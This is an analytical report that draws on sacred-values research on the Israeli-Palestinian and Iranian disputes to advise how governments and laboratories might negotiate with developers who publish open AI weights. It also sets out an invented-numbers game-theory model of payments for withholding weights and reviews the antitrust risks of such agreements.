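*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromises on offer. Ginges and colleagues classed people as "moral absolutists" if they rejected a trade for peace no matter how much it would benefit their own people. Among the settlers, 46% said Jews could never give up part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% treated both Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes in Israel as sacred, and roughly four in five refugees held the right of return sacred. The other participants had strong preferences that they might give up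 under extreme circumstances.

Each survey contained two experiments. A random third of respondents judged a basic deal for a two-state solution, another third judged the same deal with an added benefit for their side, and the rest judged the basic deal with a symbolic concession from the other side.

| Respondents | What their side would concede | Added benefit | Symbolic concession by the other side |
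|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for all wrongs done to them |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
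| Settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Settlers | Recognise the right of return as legitimate, without admitting refugees | Peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
| Refugees | Give up the right of return | The US and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
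| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel and settle only in Palestine | Peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel recognises the right of return as legitimate, but only symbolically |

The symbolic concessions added almost nothing practical. In the first settler deal, for example, Israel would already take in no refugees, so the Palestinians would be giving up a claim that the deal had made worthless. The settlers gained by seeing the other side give up something it also held sacred.

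Ginges and colleagues measured anger and disgust at each deal and support for violent opposition to it, and asked refugees whether they would feel joy on hearing of a suicide attack. Among students and settlers who were not absolutists, the added benefit reduced both outrage and support for violence, as an economist would expect. It increased both among absolutist students and settlers, and absolutist refugees reacted the same way.

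The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists, cutting the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust to 0.52 times their previous level. If 40 in 100 students had been intensely angry at the basic deal, the concessions would reduce that to about 26. The odds that a refugee would feel joy at a suicide attack fell by about the same proportion, and intense support for violence among settlers fell to a quarter. Respondents did not think these deals were more likely to succeed, so the concessions probably did not work by making peace look more realistic.

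Even so, the concessions only made people less hostile to the deals, which is far from getting them to accept one. Ginges and colleagues quote an interview that suggests how the next step might go. Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, said in 2006 that Israel should first apologise for 1948, "and then we can talk about negotiating over our right of return."

The deals were hypothetical, and participants reported feelings and opinions, which may differ from what they would do. The researchers also could not assign sacred values at random, so the absolutists may have differed from their neighbours in other ways, such as religion or trust, that changed how they reacted to money. The comparison between deals is stronger because the researchers assigned those at random.

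### Iran's nuclear programme

The disputes over Jerusalem and the right of return are old, and their subjects were sacred to many people long before psychologists studied them. In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) found a similar reaction on a recent issue, which is useful here because open weights are also new.

The researchers surveyed 1,418 Iranians online about a nuclear energy programme and 579 about nuclear weapons. They identified sacred values with a question from *Protected Values* (1997), by Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca. Respondents could say that stopping the programme was necessary, that they did not object to stopping it, that stopping it was acceptable if the benefits were great enough, or that Iran should not stop it however great the benefits. Those who chose the last answer held the programme sacred. They made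 up 14% of the energy group and 13% of the weapons group.

In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear programmes and surrender their facilities to the United Nations. A second version added $40 billion for Iran, and a third threatened more sanctions if Iran refused. The payment and the threat had similar effects, so Dehghani and colleagues pooled the results for those two versions. Among people who held nuclear energy sacred, adding either one lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. Other respondents reacted about equally to all three versions. The result did not change when the researchers controlled for how misleading people thought the deal was, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that a big payment looks like a trick.

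There was no such backfire for nuclear weapons. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that energy is the more sacred of the two, since Iran's government had defended its right to nuclear energy in nearly religious language, while many clerics called the use of weapons forbidden. But only 75 people held weapons sacred, compared with 193 for energy, so a real effect would have been harder to detect. A direct test of whether the backfire differed between the two programmes fell just short of statistical significance for anger and far short for approval, so the difference may be due to chance.

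The respondents were also far from typical Iranians. They came from email lists and websites, 83% were men, and about three-quarters of those asked about energy had a degree. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and Douglas Medin worked on both this study and the one in the West Bank and Gaza, so it supports the earlier finding but is not an independent check on it.

### How firm the refusals are

People who say they would never trade a value for any benefit may not have thought of a good enough reason to do so. Baron and Leshner call these values "protected". *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000) reports seven small experiments they ran to test this idea, mostly with students.

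Baron and Leshner began by asking 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments. On average, 57% of the students called an action unacceptable whatever the benefits. They were then asked to imagine a benefit that would justify the action. They could do so about half the time, but only about one in ten of these absolute answers changed. In a later experiment, the same exercise had a larger effect, reducing the share of absolute answers from 48% to 34% for the values people had to think about. Their other values stayed as firm as before.

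Smaller and less likely harms had a larger effect. One experiment concerned genetically engineered wheat that might kill a few people or wipe out a wild species. Some respondents said they could not accept such wheat if it did any harm, or even if it did none. Yet they approved it in 43% of cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, and in 7.5% when the chance of harm was one in ten. Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held".

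That phrase overstates the evidence. Most absolute answers did not change when participants were asked for counterexamples. The students also had nothing at stake when they judged a forest or a museum painting on a web page, whereas the settlers might have had to leave their homes. Baron and Leshner wrote that their results do not predict behaviour.

Their findings are compatible with the backfire. Someone may agree, on reflection, that a cure for cancer would justify cutting down a forest and still be furious when a logging company offers her money for it. Similarly, many of the absolutists in the West Bank and Gaza may have been people who would have softened their "never" in a patient conversation, even though they reacted badly to offers of payment.

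How a trade is described can matter as much as its terms. According to *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone has presented it as routine or tragic. The hospital director could say that the $1 million would buy equipment to save ten other children, so that the choice is between lives rather than between money and a life. In a related argument, *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan, 2013) uses the case of the American general George Marshall to argue that a taboo against a weapon may restrain people less when it conflicts with another norm.

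People may also stand on principle mainly when they have a good alternative to a deal. Tenbrunsel and colleagues had pairs of MBA students negotiate over trees on land that a Native American tribe held sacred, with one student playing the tribe and the other a lumber company (Program on Negotiation, *Conflict Management*). In *The reality and myth of sacred issues in ideologically-based negotiations*, Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009) report that sacred issues made no difference to the outcome when the negotiators thought they had poor alternatives to a deal. But the students playing the tribe had no ancestors buried on the land, and a real believer with no good alternative might still refuse, or might sign and then break the agreement as soon as it was safe.

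### What people mean by "no matter the benefits"

Food researchers have argued for a decade over whether to take such answers literally. Scott, Inbar and Rozin surveyed Americans for *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (2016) and found that 64% opposed genetically modified food. Of these opponents, 71% agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits, and this group felt more disgust at eating it than other people did.

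*No Absolutism Here* (2016), a reply in the same journal, pointed out that the best predictor of opposition in the survey's own data was how harmful people thought the food was, ahead of disgust. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* also argues that people oppose the food because they think it is unsafe and not very useful. In 2025 the original researchers, Inbar, Scott and Rozin, published a larger survey of 1,599 people in three countries, *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*. In it, 93.1% of French opponents and 87.4% of German opponents again said they did not care about consequences.

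Respondents to the new survey gave the same answer, but this does not settle what they mean by it. It is hard to believe that nine in ten French opponents would let people starve to avoid an engineered crop. More likely, many of them are sure the food is harmful and do not take seriously a question that requires them to suppose otherwise.

The same ambiguity could arise with open weights. An advocate who says that developers should never withhold a model may hold openness sacred, or may be unable to imagine a case where withholding would not hand power to a few companies. Evidence and safeguards might persuade the second advocate, but they would not address the first one's reason.

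### Applying this to open weights

None of these experiments involved advocates of open weights, and it is not established how many advocates, if any, hold openness sacred. What follows is therefore inferred from other disputes. Stallman's ethical claims about software look like a sacred value, because he rejects arguments based on advantage. Howard's case for openness depends on factual premises, so his position looks more like a strong preference. A principled commitment, as this report defines it, can be either.

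The first piece of advice is not to offer people who hold openness sacred payment for silence. Money would suit a developer whose commitment is commercial, just as it softened the opposition of settlers and students who were not absolutists. It would be riskier at a company whose researchers hold openness sacred, even if its managers do not. If an agreement needs money, the parties could spend it on repairing vulnerable software or on outside testing, which is less likely to look like a bribe.

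Threats may work no better than payments. In Iran, the prospect of sanctions backfired about as much as an offer of $40 billion did. Cutting off hosting contracts could sway a developer that publishes weights for business reasons but make one that publishes them on principle more resistant, so officials ought to find out which kind they are dealing with first.

A second piece of advice is to offer recognition, or a safeguard for the same value. A closed laboratory could publicly accept that people have a legitimate claim to control the tools they depend on, and apologise if it had exaggerated the danger of earlier open models. The laboratory would give up little materially, but so did the adversaries in the peace deals. Those adversaries, however, gave up something they held sacred. A laboratory's trade secrets are valuable but hardly sacred, so giving away an old model might look like a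 small sacrifice. Accepting outside limits on how it uses its own withheld models would be more convincing, because the laboratory would then give up some of the freedom to decide for itself that it asks open developers to give up.

If the choice really is between openness and lives, the parties should also describe it that way. That makes it a tragic choice instead of a taboo one, and people respect someone who takes a long time over a tragic choice. A company that used this language to protect its sales would be manipulating people, and once they noticed, they would have good reason to distrust the next warning.

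The last piece of advice is to ask about specific dangerous cases. People are likely to answer "Would you ever agree to withhold a model?" with a declaration of principle. A better question describes one model, the test it failed, how many people it could help make a weapon, and how long the weights would stay private. The virologists who paused their H5N1 work were answering a question of that kind. Small and improbable violations of a protected value also bother people less, so a limit on one model for a year should be easier to accept than a general power to stop releases.

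The form of the promise may matter too. Baron and Leshner cite earlier work in which protected values applied more to acts than to omissions. Not publishing a model is an omission, while signing a secrecy agreement is an act. Stallman draws nearly the same line, and others who hold openness sacred may also draw it.

### How to test the advice

Researchers could test most of this cheaply by adapting the Iranian survey. They would first ask advocates of open weights whether developers may withhold a model that fails a stated danger test. The last answer option would be "never, however great the benefits". Each respondent would then judge one of three deals, chosen at random. In the basic deal, an open developer withholds one such model for two years. The second adds a $50 million payment to the developer, and the third adds outside inspection of how closed laboratories use their own models.

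If the advice is right, the payment will make people who answered "never" angrier and leave the others indifferent or pleased. The inspections will calm the first group. If the payment calms both groups, negotiators should ignore the first piece of advice and offer money.

The main obstacle is finding enough people who answer "never". The researchers would need 300 of them, 100 for each deal. If 14% of respondents gave that answer, as in the Iranian survey, the researchers would have to survey more than 2,100 people. If half did, as among the settlers and students, 600 would be enough. Free software mailing lists would therefore be a better place to recruit than a general survey of programmers, although the results would then describe only the most committed advocates.

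A survey would still record only what people say. The researchers could follow it with a small real decision, such as asking maintainers of open-source security tools to hold back a new feature for 90 days. They would offer some maintainers $500 for agreeing, and others a public acknowledgement and a say in when the delay ends.

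## How each kind of commitment changes an agreement: a worked model

Such surveys could show whether a payment angers people, but not how large a payment a commercial developer would need. That depends on what the developer earns by publishing weights, what it could gain by breaking its word, and how its rivals would respond. The game below combines these three factors. Its numbers are invented, so only the comparisons between them matter.

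### Three commercial developers

Suppose three developers can each build an equally capable and equally dangerous AI model in every period, say every six months. Publishing the weights is worth 12 per period in total, split equally among those who publish, so each developer gets 4 if all three publish and a sole publisher gets 12.

A government values keeping these weights private at 20 per period. It offers each developer a payment *s* for every period in which nobody publishes. It pays at the end of the period, after checking that nobody has. If one developer publishes, the payments stop and the other two return to publishing permanently. The developer that broke the deal gets 12 in that period and 4 in every later period.

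Developers value future income less than current income. The discount factor *d* measures this difference. At *d* = 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today. A steady income of *x* per period is worth *x* + *xd* + *xd*² + …, which adds up to *x*/(1 − *d*). We can use this sum to calculate the smallest sufficient payment.

- Value of complying for ever: *s*/(1 − *d*)
- Value of breaking the deal: 12 + 4*d*/(1 − *d*)
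- Complying is at least as good if: *s*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 12 + 4*d*/(1 − *d*)
- Multiply both sides by (1 − *d*): *s* ≥ 12(1 − *d*) + 4*d*
- Simplify: *s* ≥ 12 − 8*d*
- At *d* = 0.9: *s* ≥ 12 − 7.2 = 4.8

Each payment of 4.8 includes 4 to replace the income the developer would have had without any agreement and 0.8 to offset the temptation to cheat. The three payments total 14.4, which is more than openness is worth to all the developers together but less than the 20 that the government gains. The deal is much more expensive if the developers are impatient. A company that may run out of money next year might have a discount factor of 0.5, and if all three developers had that discount factor, each would need 8.

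Sales revenue can replace part of the government's payment. If a developer can earn 3 per period by selling hosted access to a withheld model, and would lose those sales once anyone published an equal model, the government has to add only 1.8.

In a repeated prisoners' dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, so patient players may cooperate without outside help. In this model, three developers that withhold their weights without payment get nothing, while three that publish get 4 each, so patience and trust among them can't make withholding worthwhile.

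The threat to resume publishing is at least believable. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished threats that a person would want to carry out from threats that would hurt the person to carry out. Once the deal has collapsed, publishing earns the other two developers 4 instead of nothing, so they would want to carry out their threat.

### Replacing one developer with a principled one

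Now suppose one of the three publishes everything on principle and takes no payment. If the two commercial developers withhold, either could break the deal, but it would have to share the 12 with the principled developer. It would get 6 once, then 4 per period after the other resumed publishing:

*s* ≥ 6(1 − *d*) + 4*d* = 6 − 2*d*, or 4.2 at *d* = 0.9.

The government now pays 8.4 in total instead of 14.4, and two of the three developers keep their promises. But it gets almost nothing for its money, because anyone can download equally dangerous weights from the third developer. The commercial developers cost less to restrain because their restraint has lost most of its value.

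The agreement works again if the principled developer holds a threshold position and withholds dangerous models without being paid. The cost then depends on what that developer would do after someone else published a dangerous model.

If the principled developer's limit is fixed, it keeps withholding its weights after a breach. A commercial developer that broke the deal would get 12 once and then share the market with only one rival, at 6 each. The two commercial developers would therefore each need 12 − 6*d*, or 6.6, to keep to the deal. If the principled developer judges danger by what is already available, it would publish too after a breach, and the commercial developers would each need only 4.8.

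A moving threshold therefore makes the agreement cheaper for the government in this game, because a breach is less profitable. But the agreement is still poor value if an outsider publishes first, since the principled developer would then publish too. A fixed limit costs the government 3.6 more per period, but under it one developer keeps its dangerous weights private whatever the others do.

### When openness becomes more valuable

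Suppose the value of publishing rises from 12 to 24 because, for example, cloud companies start paying more to host open models. With three commercial developers, every figure in the derivation doubles:

*s* ≥ 24 − 16*d*, or 9.6 at *d* = 0.9.

A developer that still receives 4.8 will break the deal, because complying is worth 48 over the whole future and breaking it is worth 96. The old payment would be too low however patient the developer was, since even one that valued future income as much as present income would want 8. The new total of 28.8 exceeds the 20 that the government gains, so the government should let the agreement lapse.

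| Case, at *d* = 0.9 | Each paid developer needs | Total cost | Dangerous weights stay private? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three commercial developers | 4.8 | 14.4 | Yes |
| Two commercial, one that always publishes | 4.2 | 8.4 | No |
| Two commercial, one with a fixed threshold | 6.6 | 13.2 | Yes |
| Two commercial, one with a threshold that moves after a breach | 4.8 | 9.6 | Yes, until somebody breaches |
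| Three commercial, openness worth 24 | 9.6 | 28.8 | Only if somebody pays the higher price |

The developer with a fixed threshold would withhold at 24, as it did at 12. This assumes that principle means keeping the threshold fixed, but a real developer might compromise its principle at 240.

Meta's reversals suggest that such values can change within months. Economists who study openness also treat it as a choice that varies with competition. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) presents a game in which a developer that expects to lose to a rival in the next period does best by being as open as possible now. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes a developer that gives up direct revenue for reputation when it opens its model. A commercial developer may therefore want to publish more when it falls behind, whatever it promised while ahead.

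The parties could tie the payment to the value of openness. With three developers and *d* = 0.9, each would get 40% of the total. But the developers know the value of openness better than the government does and would have an incentive to exaggerate it.

### Assumptions that matter

The principled developer's refusal defeats the agreement because all three developers are equally capable. If the principled developer's models were one period behind, the other two could still delay each new danger by six months, which might be worth 8.4 if somebody used the time to repair software. If one developer were far ahead, the government would have to pay only that one until the others caught up.

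The game also assumes that nobody detects a breach until the weights are public. If inspectors could stop half of all attempted releases in time, three commercial developers would each need 4.2 instead of 4.8. Preventing the release of dangerous models would matter more than the money saved.

Permanent punishment is harsh, but developers would need more to comply if the punishment were more lenient. If the parties restored the agreement after one period of open publishing, each developer would need about 8.2. Restoring it would also protect people only from the next generation of models.

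Someone also has to be willing to pay, and the game has no way to enforce the payer's promise. A government could stop paying after an election, and a closed rival could stop when it no longer feared open competition.

### Hold-outs and the power to refuse

The government in the game would have 5.6 left after paying the developers 14.4, but it gains nothing until all three have signed. If two have accepted 4.8 each, the last can demand up to 20 − 9.6 = 10.4. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait and sign last.

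Kominers and Weyl (2010), in *Concordance among Holdouts*, discuss the same problem for a buyer who needs every plot of land on a site. They argue that if each of many sellers has a full right to refuse, trade eventually stops. Adding developers to the game makes the deal harder even when nobody holds out, because each could take the whole 12 by cheating. At *d* = 0.9 the total cost is 10.8 + 1.2*n* for *n* developers, so a deal with seven costs 19.2 and a deal with eight costs 20.4, which is more than the government would pay.

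The Coase theorem says that people will always reach an efficient bargain if bargaining is free and agreements are enforceable. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, object that people first decide whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain. In their example, the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small bargaining costs can prevent the efficient one. In the model here, joining the three-way deal improves a developer's position by 0.8 per period, worth 8 over the whole future, so a one-off legal bill of 9 would keep it out.

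A party can also gain by waiting when bargaining costs nothing. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives examples in which people stay out while others provide a shared facility, then negotiate for access. A developer might similarly let its rivals set up the testing and the payments, then offer to sign when they most need its signature.

One remedy is for the government to offer all three developers 5 each per period, on the same day, with the whole offer void unless all of them accept. A developer that refuses then gets 4, so a commercial developer should sign. This works only if the government can't improve its offer afterwards. It is an application of Schelling's main idea, that a negotiator can gain power by giving up the freedom to concede. If the legislature had authorised 5 per developer and would not meet again before the deadline, developers would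 believe officials who refused a demand for 10.4.

Such an offer would also help to distinguish a hold-out from a principled refuser, who would still say no. Without the offer, the two can sound identical. Schelling observed that commitments are more convincing when they rest on a principle than on an arbitrary figure, because conceding would discredit the principle. A company that wants 10.4 therefore has a reason to say that it could never withhold a model. It may also encourage its researchers to insist on openness, as union officials in Schelling's essay stir up their members before a wage negotiation so that the officials cannot accept less.

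When a developer would like to concede but has promised openness, Schelling suggests helping it reinterpret its promise in a way that allows it to concede. A company that said it would publish "our models" could explain that it had always meant models that passed its safety tests. The other parties should accept this explanation without celebrating it as a surrender, or the company may decide that conceding would do it too much harm.

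Developers can also bind themselves with money. In Schelling's example, a house buyer makes an enforceable bet that he will pay no more than $16,000, and loses $5,000 if he pays more. If each commercial developer in the three-way game deposited 8 and lost it by publishing, a payment of 4 would be enough. Schelling warns that the other side may persuade whoever holds the bet to cancel it, so the deposit should be with someone who would gain nothing by returning it.

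*Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling's reliance on microeconomics and a narrow American view of the Cold War led him to misrepresent how the parties bargained over Cuba and Vietnam. The objection applies to this game too. A developer that feels insulted by an offer may reject 5 even though 5 is more than 4, and the experiments on payments that backfire support this concern.

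### When rivals agree not to release a product

An agreement between competitors to keep a product off the market looks very much like a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts ordinarily rule the agreement illegal without hearing any justification.

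Felstead (2025) applied this in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which developers stop work on models that fail danger tests and on similar models. The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange to stop.

| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement |
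| Each hires the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Intermediate; a court might weigh the benefits |
| The developers sign a contract to pause | Considerable |
| A law requires them to pause | None from complying with it |

The deal in the game is closest to the contract, with payments added. Schelling noted that compensation between competitors can be evidence of illegal collusion. A closed laboratory that paid open developers to withhold their weights would be in an especially bad legal position, because it would be paying to remove free competitors to a product it sells.

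Safety may not be an adequate defence. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an American society of engineers once banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but notes that the features that make a pause effective, such as verification and consequences for defecting, also help prove that an agreement exists.

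Companies already face a case of this kind. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. They seek triple damages. Their complaint cites no leaked emails and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It alleges that Dario Amodei proposed the agreement in an essay and that rival executives accepted it in their replies.

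Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. A developer with a fixed threshold is therefore fairly safe. A developer that announces it will withhold weights for as long as its rivals do is less safe, because plaintiffs could call the announcement an offer. This is a drawback of what seemed a good solution for a developer unwilling to promise secrecy.

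Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports a speech in which the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. A Senate bill introduced in July, *S. 5105 (119th)* (Policy Soup, 2026), addresses how competition law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. Agreeing to withhold a model that failed a test goes much further than sharing the result.

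Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One said that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the experts. Developers can already ask the agencies for an opinion on a particular plan, but an answer often takes months, according to the online law and policy journal Just Security. By then an open competitor may have caught up with the model in question.

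European law poses a similar risk. In 2021 the European Commission found that five German carmakers had colluded to avoid competing on technology that cleaned exhaust gases better than the law required. Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* describes this as the Commission's first finding that limiting technical development amounted to a cartel, with fines of €875 million. AI developers who agreed to withhold a dangerous model would have a better excuse, because the carmakers held back technology that would have made people safer. But Daimler, which revealed the cartel, received full immunity according to the law firm Kramer Levin, so each member of a secret agreement would have a reason to report it first.

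Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at a stated level of danger, though he thinks such a law is unlikely soon. It would also solve the hold-out problem within the country that passed it, since developers cannot opt out of a law.

### Which means of influence works on whom

Payment is only one of the ways to change a developer's conduct, and the others affect the game differently.

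| Means | Commercial developer | Principled, always publishes | Principled, with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Works while it exceeds the gain from cheating | Usually fails and may cause anger | Unnecessary above the threshold |
| Regulation | Works if the expected penalty is large enough | May secure obedience, but also political opposition | Welcome if its limit matches the developer's own |
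| Evidence of danger | Works if the developer expects to suffer from the danger | Works only if its principle rests on factual claims | Decides whether it publishes |
| Safeguards against abuse of power | Little effect unless they also replace lost income | May help if it fears concentrated power | Make long withholding easier to accept |
| Dealings with a state | Strong if it needs chips, licences or customers | Weak as a threat, better as a request for a general law | Useful for testing and for binding rivals |

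To deter every developer without any payment, the expected penalty must exceed 12 per period. A penalty of 5 would outweigh the 4 that each developer gets when all three publish, but not the 12 that one developer gets by publishing when the other two obey. If regulators catch only half of all violations, the penalty itself must exceed 24.

Evidence can reduce the payment or replace it. Suppose tests convince all three commercial developers that each would lose 2 per period whenever anyone's dangerous weights were public, perhaps through attacks on its own systems. Publishing alone is then worth 10 and publishing together 2, so each needs a payment of 10 − 8*d*, or 2.8. If the expected loss reaches 4.8, they need no payment, and the game becomes a prisoners' dilemma that patient developers can solve. If the harm would fall entirely on strangers, a purely commercial developer would still need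 a payment of 4.8.

Safeguards such as outside inspection of closed laboratories do not affect a commercial developer's decision, but they might persuade a principled developer to adopt a threshold. In the game, that change is worth far more than a discount on the other two signatures, because the government buys no signatures without it.

A state can offer a developer compensation that competitors cannot lawfully offer each other. Schelling noted that when only one party can perform an act, the others often share the burden by conceding something on another subject. Continued hosting contracts for Moonshot, or a Chinese rule that also bound its domestic rivals, would be concessions of this kind. They would work like the payment in the game only if the governments could withdraw them after a breach.
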